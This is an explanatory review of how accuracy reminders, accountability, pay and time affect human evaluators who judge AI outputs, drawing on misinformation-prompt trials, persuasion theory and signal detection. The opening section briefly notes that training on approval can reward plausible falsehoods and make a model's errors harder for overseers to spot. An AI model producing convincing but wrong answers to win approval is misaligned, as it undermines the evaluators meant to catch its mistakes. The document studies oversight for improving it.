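# Accuracy prompts, accountability, incentives and time as defences for human evaluators of AI outputs

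## What evaluators do and what changing their conditions can alter

Developers of AI systems rely on human evaluators to read AI outputs and decide whether they are correct or good. Developers use these verdicts to train a model, to test it, or to review its work before anyone acts on it. Evaluators make mistakes, and the worrying ones are those where they accept wrong answers that look right. An organisation can respond by training its evaluators or choosing better ones. It can also keep the same evaluators and change the conditions in which they judge, by reminding them to think about accuracy, making them answer to a reviewer, paying them for being right or giving them more time. These changes are situational defences, and they are appealing because a manager can add them to an existing process without teaching or replacing anyone.

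### Checking one sentence

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave online workers a typical evaluator's task, which was to judge individual sentences from a chatbot's answers. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a typical example, a user asks why some lakes are green, the chatbot explains that phosphorus and nitrogen drive algal blooms, and the worker has to judge the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." The worker must work out which elements the sentence refers to and what it claims about them, search the web, weigh the results and choose a label such as "Accurate", "Inaccurate" or "Unsupported".

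This sentence is accurate. Across the whole set, individual workers agreed with a panel of trained fact-checkers 75.1% of the time. About a quarter of their labels therefore differed from the panel's, even though they had been told in the tutorial why the work mattered and urged to put quality ahead of quantity.

Errors like these matter because developers use the labels to train models to obtain human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the method into three parts. First, people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers then use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its answers get high predicted scores, with a penalty if it drifts too far from the version they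 started with.

Developers use evaluators' approval as a measure of quality because they often have nothing better. A program can check a calculation, but many realistic language tasks have no reliable automatic check, as Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. AI raters can take over part of the work, and in the Gemini study the AI rater was right more often than the workers (87.7%). Jain and colleagues still expect people to supply the labels that train such raters and the judgements that test them. Relying on approval rewards whatever evaluators accept, including plausible falsehoods, and some experiments have found that RLHF makes a model's errors harder to spot.

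The four defences are meant to make it harder for a wrong answer to win that approval. An accuracy prompt is a short message or question that draws attention to whether something is true. Accountability means that evaluators expect to have to justify their judgements to someone else, such as a reviewer. An accuracy incentive is pay, or another reward, that depends on judging correctly. More time can mean a later deadline or an enforced pause before the evaluator may answer.

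Unlike training, these changes don't teach evaluators anything new. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the benefits of training overseers, and of showing them a system's confidence scores, as inconsistent. When Jain and colleagues went back to the same pool of Gemini raters, who by then had more experience of fact-checking, the raters' unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Jain and colleagues attributed the gain to practice. But the raters had also slowed down, from about 25 sentences an hour in the first wave to about 13 across the four experiments of the last one, so some of the gain may have come from spending more time on each sentence.

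### What a judgement needs

Suppose the chatbot had named the wrong nutrients. To catch the error, an evaluator needs the attention to notice that the sentence makes a claim worth checking, the motivation to check it, and the opportunity to do so, meaning enough time and quiet. She also needs the skill to search well and understand what she finds, and evidence from sources within her reach that settles the matter. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists similar factors that stop overseers from noticing trouble, including short presentation times, bad interfaces and too little attention, motivation or training.

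Accuracy prompts act on attention, accountability and incentives act on motivation, and extra time acts on opportunity. None of them supplies skill or evidence. They can only get an evaluator to use the skill she already has and the evidence she can reach. A motivated evaluator with enough time may look for more evidence, and the Gemini raters were free to search the web. But this isn't possible for someone who must judge a summary of a document she cannot open, or a proof in a field she never studied.

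The reasons for expecting even that much come largely from two theories of persuasion. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, assume that people want to hold correct opinions but vary in how much work they will or can do to form them. They call careful thought about the relevant information "elaboration". When people have both the motivation and the ability to think carefully, persuasion takes the "central route" and depends on the quality of the arguments. When either is missing, it takes the "peripheral route", and people rely on cues such as the speaker's attractiveness or credentials. Ability here covers knowledge of the topic, freedom from distraction and whether the message is comprehensible. It therefore includes both opportunity and skill, and extra time helps only with opportunity.

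Both conditions have to hold, which limits what incentives and accountability can do. In Petty and Cacioppo's analogy, one student has studied for a multiple-choice exam and reasons about each question. Another does not know the material and relies on rules of thumb, such as that the first option is seldom correct. Paying the second student for right answers would not teach him the material, and he would probably just apply his rules of thumb more carefully.

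Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, similarly distinguished systematic processing, the effortful scrutiny of arguments, from heuristic processing, which relies on simple learned rules like "experts know best". She had undergraduates read an interview in which a university administrator either praised or disparaged students, then gave two or six arguments for a position, for instance that the university should switch to trimesters. Among readers who expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, six arguments changed opinions more than two did, and the administrator's likeability made no difference. Readers who expected to discuss a different topic were persuaded more by the likeable administrator, regardless of the number of arguments.

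*A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) sets out the mature version of Chaiken's theory, which adds a rule for when people stop thinking. People start with mental shortcuts and turn to effortful scrutiny only if their confidence in a judgement is still below the level they want, called the sufficiency threshold. They can therefore be led to think harder by raising the confidence they want or lowering the confidence they have. Accountability and incentives aim to raise the confidence they want. But a fluent, well-organised wrong answer raises the confidence they have, and may bring it up to the threshold before they have checked anything.

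Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* reports that a 2015 meta-analysis by Carpenter, covering 134 effects, broadly confirmed the model's central prediction. Critics say the model is so flexible that it is hard to falsify. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) disputed both theories, arguing that persuasion has a single route, in which one process handles information whether it is easy or hard to use. On either account, people need motivation and ability to get through the harder material, so the dispute matters little for evaluators.

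A bigger difficulty is that these experiments mostly measured whether people changed their minds, while an evaluator's job is to be right. Chaiken's involved readers responded more to six arguments than to two, but this may itself have been a shortcut, since Chaiken and Ledgerwood list "argument length equals argument strength" as one. The trimester question also had no established correct answer against which to check the readers' judgements. Petty and Cacioppo concede that a person can seek the truth impartially and still not reach it.

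### When careful reading goes wrong

Careful thought can also be biased. Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, asked people for their opinion of a new telephone answering machine. They told some participants that they belonged to a small group whose views would count heavily and that the machine would be sold in their area. They told the others that they were part of a large group, that individual opinions were unimportant and that the machine would be sold elsewhere. Everyone then read a favourable description, either from *Consumer Reports*, a credible product-testing magazine, or from a promotional pamphlet by the discount chain Kmart. Its arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture.

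Participants who thought their opinion unimportant went by the source and ignored the arguments. Those who thought it important followed the arguments when these were clear, even if a credible source gave weak ones or a dubious source gave strong ones. When the description was ambiguous, they still thought hard about it, but the source influenced what they thought. Mixed evidence from *Consumer Reports* prompted favourable thoughts about the machine, and the same evidence from Kmart prompted unfavourable ones.

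This finding is the most directly relevant to situational defences, because telling people that their judgement counts is close to what accountability and incentives do. It worked when the text contained enough information to settle the question. When the text did not, people put some of the extra effort into elaborating a first impression. Many of the outputs that most need a human check probably lack that information, since software can increasingly settle the easy claims alone.

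Motivation can make people better at judging how reliable a cue is without freeing them from its influence. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe a 1998 experiment by Darke and colleagues in which students learned that 80% of their peers supported, or opposed, a new comprehensive exam. Students whom the exam would affect gave more weight to a poll of 1,000 than to a poll of ten, while unaffected students did not. But the affected students' thoughts about the exam still leaned towards the majority view.

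The motive behind the effort matters too. Chaiken and Ledgerwood distinguish the wish to be accurate from the wish to defend existing beliefs and the wish to make a good impression. In a 1996 experiment by Chen and colleagues, people expected to discuss an issue with a partner whose opinion they knew. Those primed to get along with others thought about the issue as much as those primed to be accurate, but ended up much closer to the partner's view. Measuring the number of thoughts or the time spent would therefore not have distinguished the two groups.

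When the cue is a machine's own recommendation, the tendency to follow it and neglect evidence against it is called automation bias. *Check the box!* (2023), a study of AI-assisted hiring, attributes this bias to Petty and Cacioppo's peripheral route, in which people rely on the recommendation instead of searching for information. This cannot fully explain the bias, because the study also cites earlier work in which people looked at the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice. Those people seem more like the motivated readers of the ambiguous XT-100 description than like people who were being lazy.

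Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice. A stricter definition is more useful here, which counts accepting a wrong answer as over-reliance only if the evaluator could have done better alone. In the Gemini study, Jain and colleagues also gave some workers an AI assistant that searched the web and offered its own verdict on each sentence. They looked at the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. Among these, where the assistant's verdict was wrong, workers who never saw it were right only 61.5% of the time. Workers who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdict did significantly worse, and only the extra errors are over-reliance in the stricter sense. Where the assistant was right, the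 same display raised accuracy from 71.3% to 86%.

### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Whether suspicion corrects over-reliance depends on a distinction from signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

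In a simple model, each output gives the evaluator a weaker or stronger impression that it is wrong. Wrong outputs give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap, so she has to choose a cutoff beyond which she rejects an output. Her acceptance threshold, which is how convinced she must be before she accepts an output, sets this cutoff. Discrimination is how well her impressions separate wrong outputs from right ones. She can change her threshold at will, but to improve her discrimination she has to use evidence better.

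To measure discrimination, count a hit whenever the evaluator rejects a wrong output and a false alarm whenever she rejects a right one. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. If the impressions in each group follow normal curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means that the evaluator rejects right and wrong outputs at the same rate.

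Take a batch of 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong, and two evaluators, the second more suspicious than the first.

| | First evaluator | More suspicious evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 10 | 14 |
| Right outputs rejected (of 80) | 8 | 18 |
| Hit rate | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.225 |
| d′ | 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28 | 0.52 − (−0.76) = 1.28 |
| Correct judgements (of 100) | 10 + 72 = 82 | 14 + 62 = 76 |

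The suspicious evaluator catches four more errors than the first evaluator but also rejects ten more good outputs. She would look better if only caught errors were counted, but her discrimination is the same and she makes six fewer correct judgements. Her total is even below the 80 that an evaluator would score by accepting everything unread. If the first evaluator's discrimination improved so that she rejected 14 wrong outputs while still rejecting only 8 right ones, her d′ would rise to about 1.81 and her correct judgements to 86.

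With these numbers, the stricter threshold is still better if accepting a wrong output does more than two and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it may well do in a medical or security review. Suspicion also helps more when a larger share of the outputs is wrong. In a batch of 50 right and 50 wrong outputs, the suspicious evaluator would judge about 74 correctly and the other evaluator 70.

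The persuasion theories allow for both kinds of change. Chaiken expected people who relied on shortcuts to accept more conclusions they should have rejected and reject more they should have accepted. A defence that replaced shortcuts with impartial scrutiny should then reduce both kinds of error and raise d′. Petty and Cacioppo also describe influences that encourage unfavourable thoughts whatever the merits of the message. A defence that worked this way would mostly move the threshold. If a study shows participants only wrong outputs, its results cannot distinguish these effects, because both lead participants to catch more errors.

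## Accuracy prompts

Psychologists have tested accuracy prompts on tens of millions of people, but almost all of them were social media users deciding which news to share. Evaluators have to decide whether something is true, so how much of the evidence applies to them depends on why the prompts work.

### The inattention account

Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,015 people, who rated true headlines as much more accurate than false ones, but this made little difference to which headlines they would share.

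*Developing an accuracy-prompt toolkit to reduce COVID-19 misinformation online* compared accuracy judgments with willingness to share, using 20 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false. One group of Americans was asked whether each headline was accurate, and said yes to 67.7% of the true headlines and 40.9% of the false ones. A separate group was asked whether they would consider sharing the same headlines, and said yes to 54.1% of the true ones and 48.3% of the false ones, a difference that could easily be chance. If declining to share counts as rejecting a headline, d′ was about 0.69 for judging and 0.15 for sharing.

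The inattention account attributes the mismatch to distraction. On this account, most people want to share only accurate news and can tell true from false moderately well. But a social media feed draws their attention to other things, such as how a post makes them feel, so they don't think about whether the post is true. A prompt brings truth back to mind, and people then use what they already know to hold back posts that seem false to them.

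Proponents of the account have formalised it as a "limited-attention utility model". In a simplified version, the appeal of sharing a headline is

a × w × p + everything else that makes it appealing

where p is how true the headline seems (positive if it seems true, negative if it seems false), w is how much the person cares about accuracy, and a is how much attention accuracy gets, from 0 to 1. A prompt raises a. The resulting gain in how well sharing tracks the truth is

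(increase in a) × w × (average p of true headlines − average p of false headlines)

Two rival explanations of why people share falsehoods correspond to the other terms. If people share them knowingly, to help their side, w is small. If people are fooled, p is about the same for true and false headlines. A prompt does very little in either case. It also does nothing for someone who is already giving accuracy full attention, which is the main problem with prompting evaluators.

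### A typical experiment

Most of the experiments follow the same design. Researchers take false headlines from fact-checking sites and true ones from mainstream news outlets, and format them all as Facebook posts. Participants see the posts one at a time, in random order, and say how likely they would be to share each one. Beforehand, a randomly chosen group receives a prompt, which most commonly asks them to rate the accuracy of a single unrelated headline, supposedly as part of a pretest. The prompt contains no information about the headlines that follow.

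The usual outcome measure is "sharing discernment", the average intention to share true headlines minus the average intention to share false ones. If a prompt made people equally reluctant to share everything, this difference would stay the same. The measure therefore partly separates better discrimination between true and false headlines from a stricter threshold for sharing.

The toolkit experiments compared several kinds of prompt across a total of 9,070 participants. Without a prompt, people were about 6 percentage points more likely to share a true headline than a false one.

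| Prompt | What participants saw | Change in sharing discernment |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | One unrelated headline to rate for accuracy | About +3 points |
| Long evaluation | A series of such headlines, with feedback on each answer | About +6 points |
| Importance | A question about how much they care about sharing only accurate news | About +3 points |
| Tips | Four short tips for spotting false news | About +3 points |
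| Norms | A statement that most other people think accuracy matters | No significant change |

The tips worked about as well as the single headline, even though only the tips contained advice. The researchers concluded that the prompts work almost entirely by directing attention rather than by teaching. The long version may be an exception. It told people which of their answers were wrong, so some of its larger effect could come from a small amount of training.

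### How large the effects are

The most complete summary is Pennycook and Rand (2022), *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread*, which pools 20 experiments that their own group ran between 2017 and 2020 with 26,863 American participants. The scale for sharing intentions ran from 0 (extremely unlikely) to 1 (extremely likely).

| Average sharing intention | No prompt | Prompt |
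|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 0.396 | 0.404 |
| False headlines | 0.341 | 0.309 |

In the statistical model, prompts lowered intentions to share false headlines by 0.034, which is 10% of the level without a prompt. The change for true headlines was indistinguishable from zero. Sharing discernment, the gap between intentions to share true and false headlines, rose by 0.038 from 0.053, or from about 5 points to about 9 on a hundred-point scale. This 72% increase looks large mainly because participants who saw no prompt hardly distinguished true headlines from false ones.

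Selective publication probably doesn't explain this result. Eleven of the 20 experiments were unpublished, and Pennycook and Rand analysed all 20 in the same way. But one research group, with an obvious interest in the outcome, ran every experiment. The gain in discernment also varied a lot between experiments and was larger among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk than in samples that better resembled the US population.

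An independent team, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), got a weaker result in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* when they repeated a 2020 experiment by Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues. In the 2020 experiment, some participants rated the accuracy of one headline before deciding whether to share 30 others about COVID-19. Discernment, the difference between intentions to share true and false headlines, was reported as Cohen's d, a difference between averages divided by the standard deviation. It nearly tripled, from d = 0.05 without the prompt to 0.14 with it.

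Roozenbeek and colleagues first recruited 701 people, enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters as large as the original. They found no significant effect (p = 0.67), and then added 882 more people, as their protocol required. In the pooled sample, d was 0.10 without the prompt and 0.14 with it, an improvement about half the size of the original. The p-value of 0.017 isn't corrected for their having looked at the data twice, and in a Bayesian test the data were only 1.7 times as likely under the hypothesis that the prompt worked as under the hypothesis that it didn't.

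I would not read this as a refutation, and neither did Roozenbeek and colleagues. The prompted groups did equally well in both studies. The results differed because the unprompted group in the replication was already more discerning, perhaps from having seen more false claims about COVID-19 by then.

That fits Pennycook and Rand's finding that prompts help less where people start out more discerning. FORRT's atlas of replications lists this replication and another, run in Kyrgyzstan, India and the United States, under *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, and records the outcomes as mixed.

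The two camps also disagreed about whether the prompt's effect depends on political party. In the replication, the prompt had a significant effect on Democrats but not on Republicans, although the difference between the parties was not significant. Members of both camps then studied the question together. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, by Martel, Rathje and colleagues, analysed 21 experiments with 27,828 participants in 70 different ways. Judging by the totals, most of the data probably came from the experiments that Pennycook and Rand had already pooled.

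Accuracy prompts improved discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 analyses. They helped Democrats significantly more in half of the analyses, including those of single-headline prompts, which one team had named as its critical test. So the prompts work for both sides, but possibly less well for Republicans and conservatives. Few evaluators of AI outputs have a political party to defend, but some may have other reasons to approve an output, such as meeting a quota.

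### Prompts as advertisements

Saying that one would share a headline has no consequences, so trials on real platforms are a harder test of accuracy prompts. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports one trial on Facebook and one on Twitter.

The Facebook trial covered 33,043,471 American users in early 2023. Over three weeks, a research team at Meta replaced an average of 3.2 ordinary ads per treated user with accuracy prompts. In the hour after the first prompt, the proportion of users who shared any misinformation was 1.8% lower than in the control group. The effect came from the 6.5% of users who had shared misinformation in the week before the trial, among whom the reduction was 2.6%. Sharing of other posts did not change significantly. Over the full three weeks, the prompts had no detectable effect on misinformation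 sharing.

On Twitter, an academic team prompted people much more often, about three times a day for at least eight days. They rotated 50 different video ads so that users would not learn to ignore them. Across three experiments with 75,763 active users who had recently shared low-quality or questionable content, the campaign reduced such sharing by 3.7%. Only about 60% of the targeted users saw an ad, and Lin and Pennycook estimate that sharing fell by 6.3% among those who did.

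The 75,763 figure excludes a fourth experiment on 81,290 users who were less active and had not recently shared low-quality content. It found no effect, and pooling all four experiments gives a reduction of about 0.8% that could be due to chance. Lin and Pennycook reply, reasonably, that a prompt can't stop people from doing what they weren't going to do. A more awkward result is that even in the three successful experiments, the fraction of tweets that were low quality did not fall significantly. Of the trial's measures, that fraction is the closest to the discernment measured in the survey experiments.

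Small effects in field trials also depend on how researchers measure them. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behavior* (2025) tested a different intervention, a video about emotional manipulation, in two Twitter campaigns covering 967,640 users. The researchers found no meaningful effect, but showed that they could get significant results in opposite directions depending on whether they measured over one, six or 24 hours. Meta's much larger sample makes its one-hour result less fragile, but another team should still repeat it.

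### How long a prompt lasts

For an evaluator, it matters more whether a prompt's effect lasts through a working session than whether it lasts three weeks. Eight of Pennycook and Rand's experiments recorded the order of the headlines. In these, prompts increased discernment by 0.065 over the first four headlines and by 0.045 after that, though the overall decline was not quite significant (p = 0.062). Roozenbeek and colleagues found a similar borderline decline (p = 0.052), and some sign that the prompt mostly affected the first several headlines. Together, these results suggest that the effect fades somewhat, though Pennycook and Rand's data also suggest that most of it remains after the first four headlines.

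These sessions had at most 30 headlines, which participants could get through in minutes. At the Gemini raters' pace, 30 items would take more than an hour. A prompt might therefore last an evaluator quite a while if its effect fades with each item, but it would be gone after a few sentences if the effect fades with time. We can't tell which is true from these experiments, because participants saw the headlines in quick succession.

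Repeating the prompt is the obvious remedy, but the American Psychological Association's 2025 consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, reports that nudges appear to become less effective as people see more of them. The Twitter campaign showed no such decline over its run, perhaps because it used 50 different videos. An organisation that showed its evaluators the same banner every morning should probably expect a less lasting effect.

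### From sharing to judging

An evaluator who checks claims is asked whether each item is accurate, which is already stronger than an accuracy prompt. Pennycook and Rand left four experiments out of their analysis because participants had rated the accuracy of every headline immediately before deciding whether to share it, a design they called a "full attention treatment". In the model above, a is then close to 1, so a reminder can barely raise it.

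In the COVID-19 data, people asked directly whether headlines were accurate said yes to true ones 27 percentage points more often than to false ones, while the gap for sharing was 6 points. A single prompt raised the sharing gap to about 9 points, closing roughly a seventh of the difference. Some of the difference should remain, since people can have good reasons not to share a true headline. But an evaluator who has to label claims is already being asked about accuracy directly, and the experiments on sharing provide little evidence about how to improve her judgments further.

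When researchers have measured accuracy judgements, prompts on their own have done little. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (2024) tested prompts combined with "inoculation", here a video that teaches people to recognise emotional manipulation. According to a summary of the five experiments by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the video alone helped people to spot manipulative language but not to tell true content from false. People who received an accuracy prompt before the video did get better at telling true content from false. So a prompt may help people to apply a skill they have just learned. For an organisation that already trains its evaluators, combining prompts with that training is more promising than using prompts alone.

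Another analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, measures discrimination and the threshold separately across 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Media literacy training and inoculation made people more willing to call things false without making them better at telling true from false, as with the suspicious evaluator in the earlier example. Accuracy prompts had no significant effect, but only 1,150 participants received one, so the analysis could have missed a small benefit.

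Prompts also depend on the falsehood already looking false. Across 15 experiments, Pennycook and Rand found that the less accurate a headline seemed to other people, the more the prompts reduced its sharing, with an average correlation of 0.77. Roozenbeek and colleagues found the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.57. This pattern supports the inattention account, but it also means that prompts do least to stop people sharing convincing falsehoods. Pennycook and Rand say that prompts will not help people who can't tell true from false or who believe the false claim. The APA statement suggests that some replications failed because nudges work less well on persuasive misinformation.

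If an evaluator reads a fluent but false explanation of algal blooms and nothing in it seems odd to her, a reminder that accuracy matters will not change that. The reminder could help only by getting her to look something up, which the main experiments did not measure.

### Where a prompt could still help an evaluator

A prompt could still be useful in long, repetitive sessions. By the two-hundredth sentence, an evaluator may be reading "Is this accurate?" without considering the question, and a prompt could help restore her attention. But the people whose attention has drifted furthest may also miss the prompt. In the experiments that Pennycook and Rand ran through the survey company Lucid, about a third of participants failed most of the attention checks, and prompts had no significant effect on them. Roozenbeek and colleagues did not find that attentive people benefited more, so it is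 unsettled whether prompts work less well on inattentive people.

The case for accuracy prompts is stronger when nobody has asked evaluators about accuracy. When evaluators compare answers for RLHF, the tone, length and layout of an answer can distract them from whether it is true, much as other features of a post do in a social media feed. An evaluator might know that one answer contains an error, or be able to see it with a moment's thought, and still pick that answer because it reads better. The inattention account predicts that a prompt would help in such cases.

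One result suggests that accuracy prompts may not help evaluators choose between AI answers. *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders* tested the prompts in a more realistic feed, where users could "like" posts as well as share them. The prompts improved the quality of the news people shared but did not affect what they liked. Choosing a preferred answer seems closer to liking a post than to sharing it, since it expresses approval without publicly vouching for a claim.

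Developers who want preferences to reflect accuracy can go beyond reminders and ask evaluators whether each answer is accurate before asking which is better. This is close to the full attention treatment. *Self-certification* describes a stricter design for social media, in which participants rated each news post and could share only the ones they had rated true. An equivalent rule would stop evaluators from preferring an answer they had just marked as false, at least when the other answer was free of errors, but it wouldn't help with errors they had missed.

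Even on generous assumptions, a simple reminder would have a modest effect. The first evaluator in the earlier example accepted 10 of the 20 wrong outputs in a batch of 100. If a prompt cut her acceptance of wrong outputs by 10%, as it did for intentions to share false headlines, she would catch one more error per batch. With the reductions of 2.6% to 6.3% from the advertising trials, she would have to judge about 160 to 380 outputs to catch one more. A reminder that takes a few seconds could still be worthwhile at that rate, as long as she did not start rejecting more good outputs.

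Nobody appears to have measured how accuracy prompts affect evaluations of ordinary AI outputs. The Gemini raters all received the same instruction to put quality first, so there was no unprompted group for comparison, and tests of prompts on AI text have used text meant to persuade. A proper test would randomly assign evaluators to receive prompts or not, give them both right and wrong outputs, and track d′ throughout a session. It should include preference comparisons as well as accuracy labels because, according to the inattention account, prompts could help most with preference comparisons.

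## Paying evaluators for accuracy

An evaluator who knows that accuracy matters may still not check an output, because checking takes effort and she earns the same either way. Paying people for being right usually makes them try harder, but it makes them more accurate only when their errors come from too little effort.

### When checking is worth the trouble

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is closer to a choice than to cognitive bias or misplaced trust, which researchers often blame for it. In their account, people weigh what they would gain by engaging with the task against the time and mental effort it would take, and they go along with the AI if the effort isn't worth it.

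A simple inequality captures the idea. Suppose an evaluator will accept an output unless she checks it and finds an error. Checking is then worthwhile when

b × p × q > c

where b is the reward for a correct judgement, p is the chance, as she sees it, that the output contains an error, q is the chance that checking would reveal the error, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose an evaluator earns $1 for each correct judgement and expects one output in five to be wrong, and a check would expose half of the errors. Checking an output is then worth $1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 cents, which justifies 30 seconds of work if she values her time at $12 an hour. If the AI improves and she expects only one output in twenty to be wrong, a check is worth 2.5 cents, which justifies 7.5 seconds. The Gemini raters judged 25 sentences an hour, an average of 2.4 minutes each.

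The errors that remain may do as much harm as before, but the evaluator has only a quarter of the financial incentive to look for them. To make a check worth 10 cents again, her employer would have to raise the reward to $4. These figures assume that the employer marks every judgement. If it marks only one in ten, the expected reward for a correct judgement falls from $1 to 10 cents, and a check is worth only a cent even with the less reliable AI.

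Evaluators have other reasons to be right, such as pride in their work or fear of losing their jobs, and these add to b. A bonus also raises b, but it does not change q. If checking would not reveal the error, q is zero and no reward is large enough to make checking worthwhile.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 online participants, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When participants saw only the suggestion, they accepted more wrong ones in mazes of 25 × 25 squares than in easier 10 × 10 mazes. In 50 × 50 mazes, highlighting the AI's proposed path reduced over-reliance, presumably because following a highlighted line is much easier than solving a large maze. In a study of 114 participants, over-reliance fell as the pay for correct answers rose.

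Mazes are a favourable case for paying people, though. Anyone who works on a maze for long enough can be sure of the answer, so q is close to 1 and people only need to put in the effort. The researchers also counted it as over-reliance whenever someone accepted a wrong suggestion. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, point out that such counts can include mistakes people would have made anyway, and better pay could have reduced those too.

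Still, if the account is right, many experiments on over-reliance may exaggerate the problem, because their participants had little to gain from being careful. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on crowd workers who made decisions with AI. Only 47 mentioned both base pay and a bonus, and researchers seldom explained how they set the base pay. Perhaps a decent bonus would have prevented much of the over-reliance.

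### A bonus for the Gemini raters

Jain and colleagues offered an accuracy bonus to people checking Gemini's sentences. Raters earned the bonus, equal to an hour's pay, if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right. The results below are for raters without an AI assistant, on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident.

| Accuracy | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
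| All 280 sentences | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Sentences the AI rater got wrong | 61.4% | 67.1% |

The overall difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30). But the experiment was fairly small, and its margin of error includes anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 8 points.

The sentences that the AI rater got wrong were also harder for people, and on these the gain was barely significant (p = 0.049). If the gain is real, it came with a small loss on the other sentences, where the overall figures imply that accuracy fell from 71.3% to about 70%. One borderline result among several comparisons is weak evidence. But developers most need human judgement on the sentences that the AI rater gets wrong, so the experiment would be worth repeating with more raters.

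The bonus slowed the raters down, so they seem to have taken it seriously, but it didn't protect them from the AI assistant's mistakes. When the assistant's verdict was wrong, raters with the bonus who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict had about two-thirds lower odds of giving the right label than unaided raters with the bonus. Without the bonus, the reduction was slightly more than half. Jain and colleagues did not test whether those two figures differ, but there is no sign that the bonus reduced over-reliance. This contradicts the maze result.

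The payment rule may be part of the explanation. An all-or-nothing bonus gives a rater a reason to check a sentence only if one more correct label might earn her the bonus. Suppose a rater is right two-thirds of the time and rates 36 sentences, about the average in the experiments that Jain and colleagues ran without a bonus. She has roughly a 5% chance of reaching 80%, and getting one more sentence right barely changes it. Her effective b is therefore far smaller than an hour's pay. She would do better to stop after six sentences, when her chance of qualifying would be about 35%. The raters' batches also included some easier sentences, so the target was probably easier to reach than this, but raters well below it would still have little reason to try harder, as would those comfortably above it.

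A fixed target can even reward evaluators who read nothing. In the earlier example, accepting the whole batch unread would have met an 80% target.

### A prize for the best

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found no effect of a bonus on accuracy in a sample of 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the worker had to say whether it was correct. Half of the workers learned just before starting that the most accurate 10% would receive £0.75 on top of their basic £1.95.

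That is a very small incentive. A worker with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence for judging ten tables, which took nearly a minute each. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the prize may have been too low or seemed out of reach, but also suggest that the workers were already doing their best and that the task was hard.

The errors that workers missed support this suggestion. Workers caught 82% of the errors that the researchers had planted by changing the figure slightly, for instance by confusing two digits, and about 77% of those that used a figure from the wrong year or category of emissions. But they caught just 31% of the planted errors they could recognise only by understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Every screen displayed those rules, so the workers had the information but could not apply it.

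Another result from the experiment fits poorly with the cost-benefit account. The AI's first three figures were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others. Three errors in a row should raise p and make checking more worthwhile, yet the two groups judged the remaining seven tables almost identically. Either the workers didn't change their opinion of the AI, or they weren't deciding whether to check each table in the way the inequality assumes.

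### Errors of effort and errors of ability

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested a frequent criticism of experiments like these, that people would do better if the stakes were high enough. The stakes they used were higher than any employer of evaluators is likely to match. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people tend to get wrong. The students worked first on one type of problem for no bonus, then on another for a bonus of either about $1.30 or about $130 if they answered correctly. The larger bonus was more than the typical participant's monthly income.

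One problem concerned screening for breast cancer. Of the women screened, 1% have the disease. The test is positive for 80% of women who have it and for 9.6% of women who don't. What is the probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer? It is

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%

People usually give a much higher figure because they neglect how rare the disease is. Only 11% of the students' answers to problems in this form were within five points of the correct one.

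Students offered $130 spent about 40% longer on the problems than students offered $1.30. But they did significantly better in only one of the six tasks, and their error rates still ranged from 40% to 90%. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 people, mostly experimental economists, to predict the results, and on average they expected the higher stakes to improve performance by 25%.

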